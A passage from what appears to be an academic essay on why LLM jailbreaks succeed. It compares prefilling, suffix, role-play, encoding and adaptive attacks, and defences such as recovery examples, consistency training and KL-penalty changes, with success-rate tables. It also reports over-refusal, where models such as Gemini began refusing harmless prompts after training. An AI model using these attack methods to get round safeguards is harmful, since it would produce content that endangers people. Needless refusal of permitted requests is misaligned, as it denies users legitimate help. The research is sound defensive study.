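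The suffix attack held up better than the other two. Writing a harmful opening into the response is more direct than adding a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, yet after the extra training it worked far less often than the suffix attack. Suffixes may do more than change the opening. They may, for example, also make the model treat the request as less harmful. A defender of the thesis could reply that the recovery examples taught the model to turn back only from pieces of actual harmful answers, so the training gave less coverage to the openings that suffixes produce. Either way, the suffix attack lost about half of its success on one set of requests and over two-thirds on the other, although the added data contained no suffixes.

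Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about causes. The table compares the retrained model with the model before any extra training, not with one trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement may have come from additional safety training of any kind. The experiment also changed the training objective along with the data. Wei and colleagues traced competing objectives to terms such as the KL penalty, which keep a model close to its pretrained state, but the formula above has no such term for harmful requests. Qi and colleagues therefore showed that a little data can overcome the influence of pretraining when no term keeps the model close to its starting point on those requests, which is presumably easier than doing so with such a term in place.

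Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the objective can matter. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, as an attacker with access to training might. Afterwards it complied with 88.9% of harmful requests. When they repeated this with a penalty on changing the model's probabilities, strongest over the first five tokens, the figure was 4.6%. The harmful data was the same in both runs. This is an attack on training and not a jailbreak, so it bears on the explanatory claim only by analogy, but it is hard to square with the idea that data settles everything. (The model trained on recovery examples remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning too, though often less so.)

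This work all dates from 2024 and concerns small models. Later papers have largely accepted the diagnosis of shallow alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) comes close to the view that these jailbreaks are gaps in safety training, since it attributes prefilling and suffix attacks to incomplete learning at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallow alignment to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and suggests that this tendency makes models vulnerable to more than attacks on the opening words.

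*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the remedy to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Half of its training examples begin with misleading reasoning, which is unsafe when the prompt is harmful and overcautious when the prompt is harmless, so the model has to learn to correct both. The tests use misleading reasoning produced by the same procedure, so they can show that the remedy works against the kind of attack covered in training, but not whether it works against others.

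### Treating a jailbreak as an inconsistency

Besides adding recovery examples, which cover later parts of the response, developers can use consistency training to cover more kinds of prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat a jailbreak as a failure to respond the same way to two wordings of the same request. If a model refuses the plain wording, developers can use that refusal as the training target for the jailbreak wording, without writing new ones.

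They tested two variants. Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, works on the model's output. The model first responds to the plain request, and the developer then trains it to give the same response, token for token, to the jailbroken version. Activation consistency training, or ACT, works on the model's internal activations. It minimizes the average of

‖ activations on the jailbroken prompt − original activations on the plain prompt ‖²

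over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

Irpan and colleagues built their training data by wrapping harmful requests from a benchmark in several types of jailbreak, including role play, added prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. For testing, they used harmful requests from two other datasets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, XSTest and WildJailbreak. The table shows the share of prompts answered by a May 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off, and by Gemma 2 27B, an older open model.

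| Model and extra training | ClearHarm (harmful) | WildguardTest (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | WildJailbreak (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B, none | 71.3% | 44.4% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, ACT | 13.5% | 24.6% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
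| Gemma 2 27B, BCT | 3.5% | 17.4% | 72.1% | 90.5% |

BCT almost eliminated successful attacks on Gemini in the first dataset, but Gemini also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are written in the style of jailbreaks. It had answered nearly all of them before the training. The drop in answers on XSTest was smaller and could be noise, since there were only 86 prompts. Gemini seems to have learned in part to refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues attribute some of the added refusals to how they selected their final models, and expect that the usual practice of adding harmless examples to the training would prevent them.

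The Gemma results are better evidence for the thesis. BCT reduced attack success on ClearHarm about as much as it did for Gemini, but the losses on harmless prompts were only two or three points, well within the margin of error. With ACT, the attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 13.5% while the model answered slightly more of the harmless prompts, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the drop.

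The results were less encouraging for a third model, Gemma 3 4B, which originally answered 88.8% of the ClearHarm jailbreaks. This fell to 72.4% after ACT, 33.7% after BCT, and 20.8% after a method that also trains against the model's harmful responses. All three methods learn from the same kind of prompt pairs, so how often the model refused depended on the training method as well as on the kinds of prompts in the data.

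### Testing on the kind of prompt that was trained

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* changes the way the model learns from such pairs. BCT uses a fixed set of refusals generated in advance. In the on-policy version, the model responds to the jailbroken prompt itself, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request grades the response. At each token the training pushes down

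log π(token | jailbroken prompt, response so far) − log π₀(token | plain prompt, response so far)

where π is the model in training and π₀ the frozen copy. A token that the copy would have been unlikely to write counts against the model.

The test requests were new but used the jailbreak format from training, so by the rule proposed in the previous section, training more or less covered them. The table gives attack success rates for three small open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen series and one from OpenAI. It also includes an adaptive attack by another language model, which was trained separately against each defended model and gets up to eight sessions of five attempts at each request.

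| Model | Attack | No extra training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is close to what the thesis predicts for the fixed attacks. Role play and invented scenarios are standard examples of competing objectives, and they almost never worked once training covered them. But each model was tested on only about 100 prompts, so the true success rate after on-policy training could still be around 4 to 6%.

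These results cannot show whether the safety training works against other types of attack. Every fixed jailbreak used in training and testing relied on role play or a scenario, and the adaptive attacker worked from examples of the same type. None of the tests used encodings or optimized suffixes.

Some attack success rates were also low because training had damaged the model's general abilities. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b resisted every adaptive attack, but its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 62.6% to 3.5% and its mathematics score fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. Its resistance is therefore poor evidence that the new data had closed a gap in safety training. After on-policy training, the same model scored 57.6% and 88.4%, although Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both tests.

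The Qwen3-4B results bear more directly on competing objectives. After on-policy training, the model's science and mathematics scores were about the same as before, but its score for following instructions exactly fell from 84.3% to 68.4%. That score also fell in the other two models. A role-play jailbreak works partly because the model follows the user's instructions about a character or scene, so the training may have weakened the tendency that these jailbreaks exploit. If so, it lowered h as well as raising s, in the earlier notation. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that refuses more harmless requests would also score lower at following instructions.

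### Claude v1.3 and role play

An older case shows how narrowly such training can protect a model. In May 2023 Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, with four role-play attacks popular on a jailbreak-sharing site. On GPT-4, the attacks got answers to 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of the 32 harmful prompts. The paper's text gives a success rate of 0% for all role-play attacks on Claude, but its detailed results show that one attack, which also dictates how the response should begin, succeeded on three prompts (9%). On the larger set of 317 prompts, the strongest role-play attack succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude.

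Claude's refusals went beyond harmful requests. Wei and colleagues also put a harmless question about unicorns into each of the four formats. GPT-4 answered it in all four, but Claude failed to answer it in two. One question is weak evidence, but Claude seems to have learned to refuse a format more than to recognize harmful requests inside it, which resembles what BCT did to Gemini.

Other types of attack still worked on Claude. Hiding the harmful request among harmless ones succeeded 47% of the time, and encoding it succeeded 38% of the time. Asking for an agreeable opening never worked on its own, but combining it with rules against refusal phrases, an encoding and style demands succeeded 84% of the time. An attacker who could choose the best of 28 attacks for each of the 32 prompts would have got an answer to every prompt.

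We would expect such narrow protection if the training data determined which attacks worked. If Anthropic had simply made Claude more inclined to refuse, the other attacks should have failed more often than they did. But the comparison is between two companies' models, which differed in many other ways, and nobody has published results for the same Claude without the role-play training.

Role-play jailbreaks also still work on some models, although developers have had years to train against them. Before their extra training, the three small models in the on-policy experiment answered about a third of the fixed role-play and scenario jailbreaks and nearly all of the adaptive ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered two-thirds of a mixture of jailbreak types. These figures don't describe the strongest models of late 2026, but they show that some developers' training can fail to stop an attack long after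 it becomes well known, either because the data still has too few examples or because examples alone are not enough.

### What a successful repair shows about the cause

Extra safety data can stop a jailbreak that worked for some reason other than a lack of data. Irpan and colleagues chose their training prompts by finding jailbreaks that the model answered, which are gaps in outcome coverage, in the terms used earlier. We can't tell from this whether Google had already trained Gemini on similar prompts. If it had, the second round of training worked by reinforcing what the first round had covered. Qi and colleagues make a stronger case that data was missing, because they give a reason to think that ordinary safety data contains almost no refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer.

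More safety training may also make a model refuse more in general, and the best way to detect this is to test types of attack that the new data left out. Suppose the new data covers only role play. If only role-play attacks stop working, the training helped only with the type of attack it covered. If encoded requests stop working too, the model has either learned something general about harmful requests or become more likely to refuse anything unusual. Testing harmless prompts in both formats would show which, because a model that had learned to recognize harm would still answer them.

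The evidence on transfer is mixed. Claude's protection was narrow, and the steering defence discussed in the previous section worked well only against types of jailbreak in its training data. Recovery examples did transfer to suffixes and sampling attacks, but these attacks all depend on getting the response to begin without a refusal. Irpan and colleagues tested their models on a mixture of jailbreaks seen and unseen in training, and reported a single figure for both. Only 2.9% of the ClearHarm attacks on Gemini succeeded, so the unseen jailbreaks must have mostly failed too, unless they made up a very small part of the mixture. That looks like real transfer, but the same model also began refusing a quarter of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so part of the effect may be a general readiness to refuse unusual prompts.

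The remedial claim depends partly on how far protection against one type of attack extends to others. If each repair protects only against its own type, developers are left with the endless game that Millière describes. If training on a handful of types protected a model against the rest without making it refuse harmless requests, developers could close gaps they had not yet found. An experiment could test this by leaving whole types of jailbreak out of training and reporting results separately for attacks of the trained types, attacks of the untrained types, plain harmful requests, and harmless requests in both sets of formats. It would also need a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, so that any difference could be attributed to what the new examples covered.

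## Why safety training leaves gaps where it does

Some gaps in safety training are oversights. A laboratory may not have thought to include encoded requests, for example. Shallow alignment is harder to explain as an oversight, since Qi and colleagues found it in models from two companies. It may instead result from how language models learn. If so, someone who blames competing objectives can accept that these jailbreaks exploit a gap in safety training, but argue that language modelling produced the gap. The conflict between objectives would then be the deeper explanation.

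### Why training on refusals mainly changes their openings

In 2026, researchers proposed a mechanism that starts from the base model's skill at continuing text. Once a response is under way, the base model can often predict the next token with confidence. They call this autoregressive consistency and define it as follows. After some early position c, the base model gives every next token of the response a probability close to one:

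p(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁…yₜ) > 1 − ε, for every t > c

Here x is the request, y₁…yₜ is the response so far, and ε is a small number. Refusals fit this description well because most of the wording after the apology is stock.

Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss. A confident prediction makes the gradient small. The model first computes a score for every token, then converts the scores z into probabilities p that add up to one. If one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly affect the result. The matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how the probabilities respond to the scores, and its overall size is limited by

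‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σpᵢ² < 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

The parameters affect the probabilities only through the scores. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the parameters, then

‖gradient of the next-token probabilities‖ < C√(2ε)

As the base model's confidence approaches certainty, this limit approaches zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%, and each of thirty later tokens 99%. When developers train on the refusal, the loss at each token is −log p, and the push on that token's score is 1 − p. The first token gets a push of 0.95, while the thirty later tokens get 0.01 each, or 0.30 in total.

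The same thing happens at the next training step, because the later tokens are still almost as predictable as before. Each step makes them slightly less predictable. The proof assumes that training is short enough for these changes to stay small, so it shows only that later positions change slowly. The researchers also acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption about confidence. At some points in a real refusal, several continuations are plausible; for example, the model may or may not suggest a safer alternative. Training can have more effect at these points.

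### Which examples give a strong signal

Small gradients late in a refusal do not fully explain why prefilling works. Even if those gradients were large, the model would only learn to finish refusals it had started. For this kind of training, the lack of half-finished harmful answers in the data explains more than the small gradients do.

The gradients matter more in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In safety training, each pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. The training moves the parameters in the direction

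w × [ Σ ∇log p(refusal tokens) − Σ ∇log p(harmful tokens) ]

where ∇ stands for the gradient and w is a positive weight that shrinks as the model comes to favour the refusal. This data does include half-finished harmful answers. But if the model gives the next harmful token a probability of 99%, the push against that token is again only 0.01. The pushes are much stronger at the start of the response, so the model can learn to favour the refusal by changing its first few tokens. As it does, w shrinks and the pressure on all the later tokens falls too.

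A model trained with DPO can therefore fail to learn from the relevant contexts even when they are in the data. A defender of the reduction thesis can answer that the data still lacks the right kind of example, because each pair discourages the next harmful token without ever showing a refusal at that point.

Recovery examples fill this gap by training the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. The same arithmetic explains why a few hundred of them were enough. At that point, the model might give the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.1%, so training on a refusal produces a push of 0.999, close to the maximum of 1.

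The researchers who proposed the gradient argument also ran a comparison that Qi and colleagues' experiment lacked. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals of the same 256 harmful requests, and prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer still succeeded 75.3% of the time. When they trained it on recovery examples instead, the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time. They counted any continuation without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which may inflate both figures but doesn't explain so large a difference. More ordinary safety data would not have closed this gap. The protection also weakened when the prefill was longer than the 50 tokens of harmful answer in the recovery examples. Prefilling 100 tokens raised the success rate to 20.9%.

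### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also blame weak gradients at later positions. Safety training, in their account, begins to change the model's preferences throughout the response but completes the change only near the start, which they call incomplete learning. They attribute the weak gradients to a token's position, though, rather than its predictability. They argue that a later token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient, and that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradients from many terms of the loss. They define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it.

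Neither reason is convincing. These models use the same parameters at every position, and attention links a late token directly to an early one, so a longer response doesn't create a longer chain of computation between them. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples are also evidence against this explanation. Some of the refusals in those examples began as many as 100 tokens into the response, and the model learned from them easily. They should have been hard to learn if position weakens the signal, but easy if predictability weakens it, because a refusal is very unpredictable in the middle of a harmful answer.

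Bach and colleagues find undertrained parts of a response by looking for base-favored tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Near the start of a response, they counted about 45 of these in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. After about fifteen tokens, the counts were 35 and 25.

These counts are a poor guide to where training fell short. Probabilities add up to one, so any two models that differ will have some base-favored tokens. The counts were highest at the start of the response, where safety training had changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the early counts to contention between the two models' preferences and the later ones to weak training, so a high count could mean either. The most frequent base-favored tokens were punctuation, line breaks and the marker that ends a text, not harmful words. The comparison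 also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

Their experiments are more informative. One changed how the model chose each token without changing its parameters. It lowered the score of every token that the base model had scored higher, in proportion to the difference. This reduced the success rate of prefilling four tokens against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most of the model's scores on other tests moved by no more than about two points.

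They then built a similar push into training. On mathematics problems, the model learned to match a teacher whose scores exaggerated the difference between the safety-trained model and the base model:

teacher's scores = 1.2 × safety-trained model's scores − 0.2 × base model's scores

A penalty, applied on 330 harmful requests with responses, pushed the scores of the 100 most strongly base-favored tokens at each position towards zero. The table gives the prefilling results and the scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

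| Model | Prefilling success before | Prefilling success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0 | 72.7 |

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, human raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

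The method helped all four models, but Qwen-2.5 still failed on nearly half of the requests. The results also don't show that base-favored tokens were the right target. On Llama-2, Qi and colleagues' recovery examples did about as well without the penalty. Prefilling attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time with their method and 0.5% with the penalty. Optimized suffixes succeeded 1.6% and 0.4% of the time, respectively, a difference well within the variation between runs.

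### Is the gap the explanation or a link in the chain?

Even if language modelling produces the gap in safety training, the gap still explains why the jailbreak works. On this account, pretraining makes later tokens predictable, safety training then hardly changes them, and the finished model can't break off a harmful answer that has begun. Language modelling would explain why the gap exists, which adds to the first explanation without replacing it.

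Changing one link at a time tests whether both matter. Recovery examples filled the gap without undoing pretraining, and most prefilling attacks failed. Bach and colleagues' change to token selection counteracted the base model's preferences without retraining, and those attacks failed too. These results are evidence against the explanatory claim, that the gap alone explains these jailbreaks. They are compatible with the claim that these jailbreaks are gap cases, which is granted in the reply, and with the claim that closing the gap stops them.

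Another weakness of the reply is that the gap may not come from a conflict at all. The later tokens of a refusal produce small gradients because the base model already predicts them correctly, so pretraining and safety training agree at those positions. The harmful openings are missing from the data because of how people write refusals, not because pretraining opposed them. The reply fits DPO better, because there pretraining favours the next harmful token and safety training counteracts this too weakly to matter. Whether language modelling opposed safety training or merely failed to help it therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

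The mechanism also explains only some jailbreaks. It concerns positions within a response, so it applies most directly to prefilling and to prompts that demand an agreeable opening. It doesn't explain why safety data would leave out a type of prompt, such as role play or encoded text. A developer's failure to think of those prompts is still enough to explain their absence.

Where the mechanism does apply, knowing the cause can help developers look for gaps before attackers find them. Gaps that follow from a common way of training should appear in model after model, whereas simple oversights should differ from one developer to another.

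### Competition during training and at response time

A defender of the reduction thesis can accept this account of how the gap arose and still deny that objectives compete when the model answers. In the flood example, building the stadium left less money for the wall, but the stadium puts no pressure on the water. Likewise, language modelling could have limited what the model learned from safety training without working against refusal on any particular prompt.

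"Competing objectives" can therefore refer to competition during training or at response time. During training, one objective limits how much the model learns from another. At response time, a finished model has some tendency to refuse a prompt and a stronger tendency to answer it. Wei and colleagues refer to training when they claim that the root cause lies in the optimization objective, and to response time when they describe a prompt that forces the model to choose between a forbidden answer and a heavily penalized response. Evidence for one kind of competition is not automatically evidence for the other.

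Two models with identical parameters could have the same gap for different reasons. Small gradients might have caused it in one, while the developer of the other forgot to include some examples. Both models would still give the same probabilities for every response to every prompt. A gap's history affects a model's behaviour only through the parameters, so we can't use that history to determine whether the parameters contain one tendency or two.

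Pretraining helps to cause the gap in safety training, and it also gives the model its tendency to continue a harmful answer. This is why competition during training is so easy to confuse with competition during the response in the case of shallow alignment. But the tendency to continue can determine the response when the model has no tendency to refuse at that point in the answer. To show competition during the response, researchers also need evidence that the model had some tendency to refuse.

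Bach and colleagues' change to token selection comes close, because it acted while the model was responding and left its parameters unchanged. The model may already have had some tendency to refuse even after a harmful opening, which took effect once the base model's preferences no longer outweighed it. But lowering the scores of tokens the base model favors exaggerates every difference between the base and safety-trained models, including whatever safety training had added. The experiment could therefore have weakened the tendency to answer, strengthened the tendency to refuse, or done both.

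They also report that Qwen-3-8B-Instruct, before its extra training, reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 of its 384 responses to prefilled harmful requests, and that 136 of those 145 were harmful anyway. The model evidently could recognize the problem, and its safety reasoning looks like resistance. But that reasoning usually came after the harmful content, so these responses don't establish that a tendency to refuse was already active when the model began to comply.

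## Why a covered prompt can still be lost

After preference training, a model can still answer a harmful prompt even when its harmlessness data is full of similar prompts and the reward model scores every response correctly. This can happen because of the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference model. If the reference model is much more likely to comply than refuse, learning to refuse can increase the penalty by more than it increases the reward. No data has to be missing, so this challenges the claim that these jailbreaks are really gaps in safety training more directly than any account of how gaps arise.

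### The penalty and its optimum

Preference training with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that response. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was after instruction tuning. E is the average over the training prompts and the model's own responses to them. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

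Developers accept this trade-off because reward models make mistakes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on the reward alone may learn to exploit those mistakes. In practice, developers estimate the penalty token by token, as β × (log π(token) − log π_ref(token)). The penalty is therefore positive for tokens that the model makes more likely than the reference model does.

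The best possible π has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other model can do better. In the words of another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this kind of training "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses".

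Now compare two responses to the same prompt, one that complies and one that refuses. Dividing their probabilities cancels Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

log [ π*(comply|x) / π*(refuse|x) ] = log [ π_ref(comply|x) / π_ref(refuse|x) ] + [ r(x, comply) − r(x, refuse) ] / β

The trained model's log-odds of complying equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. This also holds for all complying responses taken together if they share one reward and all refusals share another.

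The left-hand side is h(x) − s(x) in the earlier notation, the pull towards answering minus the pull towards refusing. The right-hand side shows where that difference comes from at the optimum. The pressures act by degrees in the sense that a fixed reward for refusing lowers the log-odds of answering by the same amount on every prompt, however high they were to begin with.

The equation contains no term for how often a prompt appears in the training data. If a model is flexible enough to learn a separate response to each prompt, training it on ten times as many harmful requests in a given format does not change the optimum for any of them. Real models share parameters between prompts, so extra examples do affect them, but nothing in the objective should make those examples push compliance below the level in the formula.

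### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two harmful prompts both come from the distribution that developers used for harmlessness training. The reward model scores refusal 1 point higher than compliance on each, and β is 0.2. The first is a plain request, which the reference model is equally likely to comply with or refuse. The second puts the request in a role play, and the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse.

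The reward lowers the log-odds of complying by 1/0.2 = 5, which divides the odds by e⁵, or about 148.

| Reference model's odds of complying | Reward advantage of refusing | Trained model's chance of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 | 87% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2.3 | 1% |

The trained model almost always refuses the first prompt and usually answers the second, even though the reward is correct and equally strong on both. To get the model to answer the second prompt only 1% of the time, the reward would have to favour refusal by about 2.3 points.

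The difference comes from how the gain in reward compares with the penalty. To refuse the role-play prompt 99% of the time, the model would have to raise its probability of refusing from 0.1%. That would increase its average reward by 0.99 but add a penalty of 1.36, so refusing that often isn't worthwhile under this objective. On the plain request, the same refusal rate would increase the reward by 0.49 and add a penalty of only 0.13.

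The optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could give. An attacker who sent the plain request 100 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, with any penalty above zero, training can't make bad outputs less likely than they are at the optimum without lowering the total of reward minus penalty.

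*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the example. It shows that the optimum favours the worse of two responses whenever the reference model's log-odds for the worse response exceed the reward difference divided by β. The paper covers preferences in general, not jailbreaks, and calls this outcome "not a failure of RLHF itself", because the training has correctly balanced reward against penalty. A developer who wanted a refusal would still see a failure, but would attribute it to the objective rather than the data. The paper proposes adding constraints that push the model to make the preferred response the more likely of the two.

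This makes precise the claim by Wei and colleagues that the optimization objective is the root cause of competing objectives. It is also a clear theoretical counterexample to the second premise of the reduction argument, that the model would have refused if harmlessness training had covered the prompt. Real models may or may not behave this way.

### What Su and colleagues proved and tested

*Mission Impossible* presents a theorem about jailbreaks and an experiment that changes the penalty. Su and colleagues first show that, in their framework, a pretrained model will mimic harmful behaviour if its training corpus contains any. They then define alignment statistically, prove a lower bound on the probability of jailbreaking a model, and conclude that jailbreaks cannot be prevented under reasonable assumptions.

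In the theorem, the attacker keeps the harmful concept and rewrites the query around it, which changes the probabilities of the possible answers by a limited amount. The bound is higher when the attacker can change them more, or when more of the possible answers are harmful. A theorem of this kind also needs an assumption about the model after training, because no jailbreak would exist if training had made the model so likely to refuse that no permitted rewriting could undo it. The theorem therefore shows that jailbreaks remain if training leaves enough responses within the attacker's reach, but not that training must do so. It also doesn't show whether those responses are within reach because data was missing or because refusing carried too little weight.

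Their experiment with the safety reminder says more about that. In the changed objective, which they call E-RLHF, the penalty on a harmful prompt is

β × KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|xₛ) )

where xₛ is the same prompt with the reminder at the start. In the log-odds equation, the reference model's odds on xₛ replace its odds on x, and the reward term stays the same. If the reminder reduced the odds in the worked example from 1,000 to 1 to 10 to 1, the trained model would comply about 6% of the time, down from 87%, with no change in the reward.

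The actual gains were much smaller. By the success rates given earlier, the overall odds of a successful attack fell by about a fifth on one of the two benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, and by a third on the other. The reminder may have barely changed the reference model's preferences, training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or many attacks may have started with such high odds of success that even a large reduction left compliance likely. Deciding between these explanations would require the reference model's odds on each prompt with and without the reminder.

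The experiment comes close to a direct test of changing the objective alone, because the starting model, training settings and preference data stayed the same and only the reminder and the harm labels were new. The result is what we would expect if the penalty causes some jailbreaks. But most of the attacks that worked under the old objective also worked under the new one, so most jailbreaks remain unexplained.

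Later work has changed the penalty in other ways. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an anchor that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour only on harmless prompts. Removing the anchor from the method on Qwen3-8B raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.2% to 6.6%, so it seems to prevent over-refusal. But none of the paper's comparisons also applies the anchor to harmful prompts, so they don't show how much harm the penalty does there.

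### Increasing the reward or lowering the price

A defender of the reduction thesis can reply that the worked example depends on a badly chosen number, and that developers can use a reward difference of 2.3 if 1 is too small.

*BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, does this by subtracting a fixed penalty C from the reward of any unsafe response, which lowers the log-odds of complying by C/β. In the worked example, C = 1.3 would make up the shortfall. As C grows without limit, the probability of an unsafe response under the optimal policy approaches zero.

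The required reward is smaller than it may sound, because it grows with the logarithm of the reference model's odds of complying. With β at 0.2, each tenfold increase in those odds requires about 0.46 more reward. If an attacker found a prompt with million-to-one odds in favor of complying, a reward difference of 3.7 would still hold compliance to 1%. The reductionist is therefore right that, for any given prompt, a large enough reward removes the loss.

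A large penalty also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. Suppose it wrongly labels the helpful answer to a harmless question as unsafe. If the reference model prefers that answer to a refusal by 1,000 to 1, and the rest of the reward is neutral, a penalty of 2.3 will make the trained model refuse 99% of the time. With a smaller penalty, the reference model's preference for helping would have outweighed the classifier's error. The same preference helps the attacker on the role-play prompt, and only the labels distinguish the two cases in the objective.

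Developers who learn the reward from human comparisons aren't free to choose its size either. Under the earlier formula for fitting reward models, a difference of 1 means labelers prefer the refusal about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2.3 means about 91%. If the true figure is 73%, a reward model that gives a difference of 2.3 is wrong about the labelers, even if it produces a safer chatbot. How often people prefer one response to another is a poor measure of how much the choice matters, which is a good reason to use a separate safety penalty like BSO's.

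The other option is to lower β. In the worked example, reducing it from 0.2 to about 0.087 would have the same effect on the role-play prompt as raising the reward difference to 2.3. But a lower β usually applies to every prompt and gives the model more freedom to exploit errors in the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the usual defence against this problem, though not the only one. Its method steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, and did better than a KL penalty across several kinds of task.

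If developers can do without the penalty, training a model to be both helpful and harmless does not inherently create this form of conflict. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model can produce, and how likely the reference model was to produce each one no longer matters. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that such trade-offs are inherent would then apply to a popular objective, but not to preference training in general.

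### Training that stops short of the optimum

The formula describes the best possible model under the objective. Real training never finds that model, as the reductionist can object, but on prompts like the role play in the example, falling short tends to make compliance more likely. The reference model complies with that prompt 99.9% of the time and the best possible model 87%, so a run that stops early will probably finish in between.

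Reinforcement learning has particular trouble with such prompts. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every response gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the group about which kind of response is better. For a group of G responses, each with probability p of being safe, the chance that it contains both safe and unsafe ones is

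1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At even odds, a group of eight responses will include both refusals and compliance about 99% of the time. At 1,000 to 1 in favour of complying, it will include both only 0.8% of the time, so more than 99 groups in 100 provide no evidence that refusing is better. The reference model's preference for complying therefore hurts safety in two ways, because refusals are penalized and are so rare that training seldom has one to reward.

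Chen and colleagues found this problem in practice. When they trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. On the hardest prompts, the unsafe responses also became more varied as training went on. They attribute this to a term in the objective that rewards variety. When the reward can't distinguish between responses, that term spreads probability over different unsafe answers, while the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) similarly argues that, in preference training generally, good responses stay unexplored if the reference model gives them too little probability.

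The data covered these prompts in the sense that the model trained on them, but the groups contained no refusal to learn from. Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, supplies one by also training the model on a safe written response to each harmful prompt. The table gives the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks and its refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest. Beacon takes its prompts and safe responses from the training data of ThinkSafe, a supervised method.

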